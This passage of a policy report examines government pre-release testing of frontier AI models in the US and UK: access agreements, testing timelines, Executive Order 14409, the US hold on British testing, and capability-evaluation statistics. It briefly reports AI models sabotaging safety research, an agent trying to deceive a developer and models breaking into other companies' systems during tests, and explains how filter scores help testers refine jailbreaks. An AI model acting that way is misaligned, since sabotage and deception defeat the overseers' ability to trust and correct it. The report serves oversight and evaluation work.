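In the United States, a lab that signs with the institute may also be opening its model to much of the national security establishment. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from:

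- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their work covers subjects from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Microsoft cited access to this kind of expertise as a main reason for signing.

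The risk for a lab is that an agency will use what it learns for purposes other than testing. The NSA might find a model's hacking skills useful. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute, also administers export controls, and in June 2026 it used them to make Anthropic suspend two models, according to El-Mallawany. Nothing suggests that test results leaked within the department then, but a careful lawyer for a lab would want a clause limiting the use of test data to testing. If the agreements have one, it is not public.

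In June 2024 AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American institute under a memorandum between the two, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic did not sign its own agreement with the American institute until that August. A later US–UK technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, also provides for the institutes to exchange staff.

### How depth of access limits the findings

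The clauses on model versions and technical information largely determine what a tester can conclude.

Testers who can only query a model type prompts and read answers, much as a customer would. This is enough to show that the model can do something, such as write a working attack on a well-protected system. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a refusal or a hidden filter can look like inability. The number of queries also matters. If an attack works once in 100 tries on average, a tester who tries it 300 times still has about a 5% chance of never seeing it work (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

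Reduced-safeguard versions let testers get past the refusals and also help them test the safeguards. Anthropic gave the institutes models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then add the defences back. An answer obtained through a jailbreak may be garbled or incomplete, and testers can judge how dangerous it is by comparing it with the unprotected model's answer.

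Testers learn still more if they can see the safeguards working. Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. An ordinary attacker sees the same refusal at 0.51 as at 0.99, but a tester who can read the scores can see when a rewording brings the message closer to getting through, and build on it. Anthropic gave government testers such scores, along with the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses. OpenAI gave AISI comparable access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it let AISI read the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, shared its internal policy on biological misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

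Such access makes testers much better at finding holes but makes their results harder to translate into real-world risk. OpenAI noted that AISI found some failures that malicious users would have had far more trouble finding. A jailbreak discovered with the help of filter scores shows that the safeguards have a gap, but not how long a criminal would need to find it. A test with only a customer's access can give a better estimate of that time, so an institute needs both kinds of access.

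The deepest level is access to the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, testers can examine the model's internal activity and calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would alter its answer. They can also train the model further to bring out abilities that prompting missed. Access to the weights could also help testers tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, which they can't really settle through queries. It might not be enough, since methods for reading a model's internal activity are still immature.

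Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists weights among the things it supplied. Google DeepMind promised AISI access to "proprietary models, data and ideas" for research, which might include weights, but it gave no details. Labs have good reason to be careful with weights, because anyone who steals them has the model. A lab could instead run the testers' programs on its own machines and return only the measurements. The testers would then have to trust that the lab had run the programs on the right model.

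Whatever level of access the institute has, a test result applies only to the version tested, and the lab can go on training the model afterwards. Even an excellent test is weak evidence about the released model unless the lab tells the institute what changed in between.

### No duty to wait

None of the published terms obliges a lab to delay a release when a test finds a serious risk. NIST describes the American agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". The White House framework doesn't create such a duty either, because the executive order behind it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Fortune, 2026). An unpublished clause could impose one, but that seems unlikely because both governments firmly describe testing as voluntary.

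A duty to delay release would be hard to write. The parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious risk, who decides whether the model has reached it, and how long the delay may last. Testers sometimes get things wrong, and a lab could lose a month of sales to a false alarm while its competitors kept selling. Many labs would refuse to sign, or would sign and then share less with the testers.

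A lighter term would require the lab to respond in writing to any serious finding before release. The lab would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to explain why it was going ahead, and investigators could read that explanation if the model later did harm. A lab that already takes the institute's findings seriously would lose very little by agreeing.

### Voluntary terms or legal ones

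Speed is one argument for voluntary agreements. NIST says it drafted its 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

The better argument for voluntary agreements is probably that they encourage candour. Anthropic's cooperation began with consultations and grew into continuous access, including those lists of known weaknesses, which it might well have kept from a regulator. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's findings, and the two teams met about once a week for months. It is hard to imagine a law producing that kind of help. Industry groups, unsurprisingly, also favour voluntary terms. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis", according to Nextgov/FCW.

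Most of the evidence for this candour comes from the labs, which have an interest in presenting it well. AISI supports their account in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which confirms that both companies provided "in-depth model access", including tools and safeguard details that were not public. But AISI needs access to the same companies' next models, so it has a reason to be polite about them.

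The main objection is that labs control the access. This is hard to dismiss after Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had been one of the most open labs until then. The largest labs can also shape the rules. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly submitted joint edits to the draft White House framework, while companies that the White House had not invited to its briefings knew nothing of its contents.

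Governments can make some clauses mandatory and leave others voluntary. A law could require labs to provide each new frontier model before release, along with a copy with reduced safeguards, and to allow enough time for testing. The weekly calls, custom tools and lists of known weaknesses could remain voluntary, though labs might offer less of this help once the institute had legal powers.

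## Choosing which models to test, when, and which government goes first

Labs release more models than either institute can test thoroughly. On 22 September 2026 alone, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Both companies had released other major models about three weeks earlier. An institute has to choose which models to spend weeks testing, and it needs them early enough for its findings to affect the release. Because most leading labs are American, the British institute also needs the White House not to object, but the White House objected in September 2026.

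### Which models deserve a full test

The clearest reason to test a model at length is that it can probably do things earlier models couldn't. The lab's own tests usually provide the first evidence of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an upgrade that did not "advance our capability frontier", because Anthropic's larger Opus and Mythos models were already more capable. An institute that had tested those models could reasonably give Sonnet 5 only a short check. It shouldn't skip the model, since Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5's own misbehaviour as very low but still higher than for previous Sonnet models.

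Small upgrades also add up. If an institute tests only models that score at least 10% better than their predecessor, five successive upgrades of 8% each would go untested, even though the fifth model would score 47% higher than the last one tested (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). The institute can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one it tested, rather than the last one the lab released.

An institute can also choose what to test by risk area. OpenAI treated its three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. If testers had only two weeks, it would make sense to spend most of that time on hacking and biology. But that choice relies on the lab's opinion of where the danger is, which outside testers are supposed to check. They should therefore keep a little time for the areas the lab considers safe.

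Models with open weights, which anyone can download, especially need early testing. If testers find a serious problem in a model with private weights after release, the lab can add a filter or withdraw the model. A lab can't take back published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. A test before release is therefore the last one that can prevent harm, and testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

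There are somewhat fewer models to test than product names. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, as were the previous Fable and Mythos, so one set of capability tests on a version with reduced safeguards would cover both.

Outsiders rarely learn how an institute chooses which models to test. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. This may protect commercial plans, but the public usually can't tell whether AISI chose to skip a model or the lab refused to share it.

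### How long the testers get

Outside testers have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the times that labs and testers have disclosed. Several come from METR, an independent group that measures what AI agents can do.

| Model | Tester | Disclosed testing time |
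|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work took a single week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 28 days from the first checkpoint to release; preliminary results after 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | 7 days from access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks; preliminary findings 10 days after the first checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, covering two checkpoints |

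AISI's week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the shortest of these periods, although AISI had tested Anthropic's models before and presumably had many of its tools ready. The figures also measure slightly different things. METR's 28 days with GPT-5, for example, count the time from the first checkpoint to the release, and METR may not have worked on the model throughout.

Testers can save time by running hundreds of attempts at the same task in parallel. The rest of the work is hard to speed up, because people have to read what the model did, work out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test, and think of a better approach. The lab then needs time to fix the problems the testers found.

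The following calendar shows how quickly the days go. It is an invented example that uses the 28 days METR had with GPT-5.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The lab supplies a checkpoint and a reduced-safeguard version; testers connect their tools and check that the tests run properly |
| 4–12 | Testers measure dangerous capabilities |
| 13–18 | Testers attack the nearly finished safeguards |
| 19–23 | The lab repairs the weaknesses |
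| 24–26 | Testers try the same attacks, and variations on them, against the repaired version |
| 27 | The lab reviews the findings and decides whether to release |
| 28 | Release |

If the lab had supplied the model only seven days before launch, the testers would have had four days after setting up, less than half of what this calendar allows for testing capabilities alone. With enough staff, they could test capabilities and safeguards at the same time, but the lab would still have almost no time to fix any problems.

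Delays do similar damage. If the checkpoint arrives five days late and the launch date stays fixed, someone has to cut five days from the schedule. The repeat test is the easiest to cut, because by then everyone knows about the weaknesses and the lab believes it has fixed them, but without that test the institute has to rely on the lab's claim that the fixes work.

An institute could ask for an earlier checkpoint instead, but it may differ a good deal from the model the lab releases. Testing two checkpoints, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, is a reasonable compromise. Testers can do the slow work on the first and check the second for changes.

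### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In early May 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which Axios called a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. The order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is milder. Section 3 deals with access to models before release.

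Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to develop a test and a voluntary framework: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, the latter "through" the director of NIST. NIST therefore had only an advisory role in the design, and the order placed the commerce secretary between it and the departments in charge.

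The test is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that exceeds a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's head and other defence officials. The order does not name NIST among those consulted, so NIST's institute, which signed access agreements with the labs, has no guaranteed say in which models the government's newest framework covers. A general instruction to coordinate with other agencies does leave room for consulting NIST.

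The threshold is also based only on hacking ability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The American institute could still test such a model under its own agreements.

Under the framework, a lab can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says these partners should help strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so they might include banks or electricity companies.

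The 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no interval between that and public release. A lab might give the government access on 1 March, partners on 31 March, and the public on 7 April, in June or never. The period is easy to misunderstand, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a press article from late June, described it as coming before "a broader release". Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab that offered five days would still comply with the wording.

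Because section 3 also rules out mandatory licensing, a lab can decline to take part without breaking the order. It may still hesitate to decline, because the government has other ways to put pressure on it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. After that request, in late June, OpenAI's executives said that no voluntary framework existed yet.

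### Fourteen days, thirty or ninety

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. It also named NIST's director directly, while the signed order goes through the commerce secretary.

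BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win for the tech industry" but thought the two versions were otherwise substantially the same. He seems right about the legal structure, but the number of days makes a large difference to the testers. Fourteen days would have matched the length of METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and left little time for repairs, while 30 days is slightly longer than any period in the table above.

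Ninety days would have allowed much slower work, such as studies of how much a model helps people trying to carry out an attack. But a long review loses the lab sales. It can also weaken security, because some of the partners waiting for the model would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If a rival or foreign lab released a similar model in the meantime, attackers could get that model before these partners got theirs. Thirty days looks like a defensible compromise, provided that labs offer close to the full period.

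### The completed framework and its gaps

On 3 August 2026, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The framework remained secret. The announcement came just after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

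The White House discussed the framework with the labs the next day. Officials told them that the government planned to review only closed models, which remain under their developers' control, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) noted that Meta and Nvidia were developing open ones. Section 3 doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion came from the officials who designed the framework.

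Within about ten days, the White House was preparing to bring open-weight models under the framework once they reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), which cited WIRED. The original plan oddly left out these models, which nobody can withdraw after release. But the change would probably do little about Chinese open-weight models, because Chinese labs have no obvious reason to show the NSA their models before release.

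The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model passes it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. A badly designed test could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. Secrecy makes this worse, but if labs knew the threshold, they could adjust a model to score just below it.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and already has contracts with them, so they would be less able to resist pressure from the department than from OpenAI. Even so, a second group of experts able to examine the classified test would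 be an improvement.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none. The choice of partners also matters commercially, because access to an advanced model could give a security company a large advantage over its competitors. CNBC's sources said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

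The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, lists other weaknesses. The order provided no new money. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The government would also store sensitive details about frontier models in its own systems, making them attractive to hackers.

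### Joint testing, or one government after the other

The order does not mention foreign governments, but the American institute already had an arrangement with the British one. In 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. They also agreed to exchange staff. UK AISI later reported that it had begun joint testing, and the institutes published joint tests of two models before the end of 2024.

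Joint testing saves a lab from answering the same questions twice and lets each institute contribute what it does best. But two teams that share methods may miss the same problems. The institutes could instead test separately at the same time, which would give the lab more work but provide a better check on the results.

If the two governments test a model one after the other, the second is at a disadvantage. Suppose the US government uses its full 30 days, other trusted partners get the model on day 31, and the public gets it on day 38. If AISI has to wait until the American review ends, it has seven days with the model before public release. For AISI to follow the 28-day calendar above, the lab would have to delay public release until day 58. If both governments started on day 1, AISI could finish before the American period ended, without delaying anyone else's access.

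### The hold on British testing

Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, was the first model Anthropic did not submit to AISI before release, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access beyond the first American users "as quickly as possible", including to international partners.

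British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, which made the companies look less responsible for the shift. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

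The request is a good but uncertain explanation for the missing test of Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic's decision. Koopman (2026) wrote more cautiously in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that Anthropic "appears to have already followed the request". None of these accounts gives the date of the request.

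It is also unclear how consistently the White House applied its policy. A senior American official said the policy had applied "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Perhaps the US government had already finished with Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Kelly understood the request to cover Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna too. Those models had come out two days before Politico's story. A continued hold could therefore keep reduced-safeguard versions from AISI, but couldn't easily stop it from using the public ones.

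The White House mainly wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them, so a government would want to protect its own networks first. The official Politico quoted also gave a simpler reason: "they're American companies".

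AISI's testers probably query the models on the labs' own servers, which weakens the security argument, because AISI would then have no copy for a thief or a spy to steal. The labs' servers may be the greater risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent "an adversarial country from stealing the models", according to Butcher. The British could still learn about a software flaw before the Americans had fixed it, but the two countries use much of the same software, and a close ally that knew about the flaw could help fix it.

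Britain argued that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", as the Cabinet Office told ITPro, and that British policy needs evidence from the most advanced models. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed instead to the test of Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, likewise said that the institute kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Such restraint makes sense for an institute that hopes to test future models. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

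Section 3 may help explain the White House's thinking. If American officials regarded AISI as one of the "other trusted partners", their own review would naturally come first. But the order offers labs a way to give the US government early access, and doesn't tell them to withhold models from allies.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. Labs could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan and includes Google DeepMind among the labs concerned. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request, since representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Even if the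 story is right, the White House only gave the labs permission to share their models, and each lab can still refuse.

### Britain's dependence on foreign labs

The hold lasted at most about six weeks, if it began with Mythos 5.1, and Britain then regained access. AISI had done nothing to cause the hold. It had a large budget, experienced staff and good relations with the labs, but a request from one White House office was apparently enough to interrupt its access.

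A warning had come in June, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Britain wanted an exemption, but *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reports that White House officials signalled there was "zero chance" of one. Britain has little control even over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, because it belongs to an American company.

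The 2024 partnership did not prevent the dispute either. NIST's institute had signed it, but the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Britain can rely less on a promise from the institute if the White House disagrees with it, especially given the informal reporting line that PBS News described in November.

A British law could require labs to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. A lab might respond by delaying its British launch, and would have little choice if American export controls prevented it from sharing the model. Britain could then neither test the model nor buy it. Such a law would be more useful when a lab is reluctant to share a model than when the American government is reluctant to allow it.

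Britain has some influence, as the effect of Narayan's lobbying shows. AISI finds weaknesses that the labs want to fix, and the US government benefits when American models become safer. But the two governments disagree about regulation. Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the reported reversal arguing that labs could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely do so. The White House now knows that it can interrupt AISI's work with a simple request, and British ministers may remember this when they consider a rule that Washington dislikes.

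The two governments could amend their agreement so that both institutes get each model on the same day, with any exception put in writing and limited to a fixed number of days. A future White House could ignore this clause, but doing so would break a specific promise to an ally. AISI can also protect some of its work by testing open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones without a lab's help. Those tests can't replace early access to a version with reduced safeguards, and for closed models they can start only after release.

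## Testing what a model can do

Testers need to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm. They can't test this directly by letting it attack a real hospital or coach a stranger in making a pathogen, so they give it safer tasks that need similar skills. They then judge how far the results apply to the real danger.

Two joint tests from late 2024 are good examples of the method. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each shortly before release. They published the Claude results in November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a similar report on o1 in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the Claude report was the first time the two had shared results from testing the same model. The reports describe each step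 in enough detail to show what choices testers have to make, though both models are now outdated and a 2026 model has completely solved one of the main sets of tasks.

### Turning a threat into tasks

Testers start by defining who might do harm and which part of the work a model could do for them. A threat like "a criminal breaks into a company" is too broad to test, so AISI divided hacking into nine areas, such as finding flaws in software, exploiting them, and tricking people into giving access. The 2024 tests left out three of these areas, including tricking people. That gap looks more important now because in July 2026 an AI agent tried to trick a real software developer during one of AISI's tests.

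Testers then build tasks that a computer can mark. Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which testers hide a random string of characters (the flag) in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. AISI used 47 tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts had written privately. Public tasks come with records of how well people did, while private ones can match a particular threat more closely and their answers are less likely to be in the model's training data. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions.

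Biology is harder to test this way, because much of the dangerous work happens in a laboratory. The American institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. None of the questions were about biological weapons. A high score would show that a model is a useful research assistant, but testers would still have to judge how much it could help someone build a weapon. Chemistry has the same problem, since someone has to obtain the materials and carry out the steps. Neither report includes chemistry results, and AISI did not publish its biology results for either model.

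To test how well models work autonomously, the American institute gave them nine machine learning tasks, such as training a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. A model scored 0% if it did no better than a simple starting program and 100% if it matched the best human entry. Institutes care about this skill partly because an otherwise harmless model might help someone build a dangerous one.

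### Baselines and elicitation

A score of 60% could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how people do on the same tasks. LAB-Bench comes with scores from PhD-level experts, but they could skip questions, while the US institute made the models answer every one. To make the scores comparable, the institute gave the experts the score expected from random guessing on each question they skipped.

AISI's reviewers rated each hacking task by the experience needed to solve it. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Both are rough guides, because a competition team under time pressure is different from a criminal working alone.

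The other useful baseline is an older model that the public can already use. If the new model does no better, its release probably adds little to the danger.

Testers then have to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model that only produces text can't break into a computer system by itself, so testers connect it to software that carries out its commands. The software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of its work so far. The model proposes an action, and the software runs it in an isolated environment and adds the result to the record for the next step. A model working in this loop is called an agent.

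Both institutes first tried their agents on practice tasks, reviewed the attempts, and fixed the faults before running the full test. This mattered a lot for o1, because the early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when using tools and formatting its output. The testers added ways to recover from these errors and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher.

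In the Claude test, AISI also checked how much human help the model would need on tasks it had failed. In one task with three flaws to exploit, Claude consistently found two but didn't complete the core of the task even with hints. This detail is more informative than a fail alone, because a real attacker may well be able to supply one missing step.

### Repeated attempts

A model can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next, so the institutes gave each model ten attempts at every hacking task. They reported the average success rate per attempt (Pass@1) and the share of tasks the model solved at least once (Pass@10). On Cybench, Claude's Pass@1 was 26.5% and its Pass@10 was 32.5%.

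Claude succeeded on 26.5% of its attempts and solved 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%) at least once in ten attempts. The two percentages are close because it solved some tasks almost every time and never solved the other 27. If it had had a 26.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 95% of the tasks within ten attempts (1 − 0.735¹⁰). More attempts would probably have helped only a little, and Claude would have needed new skills to do much better.

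Pass@10 is the better measure of the threat from an attacker who can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked, but pass@1 is better if the first failure would set off an alarm.

The table gives the main results. "Best other model" means the highest score among the older or rival models that the testers ran for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
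|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (US, 40 tasks, Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (UK, Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK, Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Machine learning jobs (US, 9 tasks) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software tasks (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

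The o1 report lists o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so the difference is about one task.

In biology, Claude did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. It matched them at reading tables and did worse in the other three categories. o1 matched them only on tables. But when the American institute asked o1 each question about cloning DNA 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 matched the experts on those questions too.

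The question format and marking also affected the results. When the US institute made some of the multiple-choice questions open-ended, the models mostly did worse, perhaps because they could no longer eliminate wrong options. But some of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as a length of 380 instead of 379.

### What 13 out of 40 can show

Claude solved 13 Cybench tasks (32.5%), while the best other model solved 14. This one-task difference does not show that the other model was better at hacking.

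The 40 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that testers could have chosen. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples, is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7.4 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples, runs from about 20% to 48% for 13 out of 40. If testers repeated the exercise with many fresh sets of tasks, intervals calculated this way would contain the true success rate about 95% of the time. The interval for 14 out of 40 is almost the same, at about 22% to 50%.

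The same model's score can also change between tests. When the American institute reran the upgraded Claude as a comparison for o1, Claude solved 14 Cybench tasks instead of 13. Its score on the machine learning tasks changed more, from 57% in the November report to at most 49% in December. The institute had changed the number of attempts, the time limits and the rules for submitting work. Comparing scores from two reports is therefore risky even when the test has the same name.

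o1's 18 tasks look more impressive. Because both models tried the same 40 tasks, testers can compare them task by task, which is more precise than comparing two intervals. o1 solved everything Claude solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks could have gone either way, and the chance of all four favouring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. That is suggestive but still fairly weak evidence that o1 would do better on a new set of tasks. On one cryptography task, though, o1 succeeded ten times out of ten and every other model failed every time, so o1 had clearly gained at least one real skill.

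The error bars in both reports cover one standard error on either side, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. They don't account for the effect of a badly designed agent, which can be larger than the statistical error.

### Judging the real danger

Even a precise score only measures performance on the test. Capture-the-flag challenges always have a solution, while a real target may have no usable flaw. These challenges, like The Last Ones, also have no defenders. To help relate the o1 test to real targets, specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts and gave their opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

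A human uplift study measures more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do. Both reports recommended such studies for biology, with participants doing practical work in a laboratory. But these studies are slow and expensive, and would be hard to fit into the weeks before a launch.

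### From single models to trends

AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, brought together results from more than 30 models. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it covered two years of testing in areas including hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. Testing many models over time can show how fast abilities are growing, which a test of one model can't. But over two years testers also get better at drawing out what models can do, so some of the apparent progress in any such series may come from better testing.

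In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, that the doubling time had been getting shorter, and that recent models had exceeded even the earlier trend. With a doubling time of eight months, tasks would be 2.8 times as long after a year, and with four months they would be eight times as long. A difficult test that takes half a year to build may well be too easy by the time it is ready. AISI described its set of tasks as narrow, so the trend may not apply to every kind of hacking.

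AISI's 2026 tests of individual models also showed improvement. Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on capture-the-flag challenges and much better on multi-step simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 was the next model to complete The Last Ones, one of those simulated attacks. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

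The gap between open and closed models has been narrowing. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So even if a lab keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability only about half a year later.

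In biology, AISI has moved towards testing what agents can build. In October 2026 it published a test of whether coding agents could recreate specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. SecureBio measured something similar in Astra. If agents can reliably recreate these tools, restricting access to the originals will protect the public much less.

UK AISI also tests whether a model would misuse its abilities without anyone asking it to. In April 2026 it reported on whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research. One version of the test checked whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did. A capability test can't show this, since a model that is able to sabotage research may never do so.

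### How tests mislead

The most common error is probably to underestimate a model by giving it too few resources. In 2024, cutting Claude's limit from 100 messages to 50 barely changed its Cybench score. But by 2026, when AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) for a task, its performance was still improving at the limit, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). A score obtained under such a limit is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A foreign intelligence service might well spend more on one important target than the American institute can spend on a whole test.

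Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore argues that labs should rely more on gradual release and continuous monitoring than on pre-release tests. This approach seems right for long-running agents, but it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

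Leaked tasks can raise scores, because a model can then answer from memory. In 2024 AISI found that Claude did slightly worse on private tasks than on public ones, and leakage may have been the reason. But AISI couldn't tell, because there were few tasks and the two sets differed in other ways.

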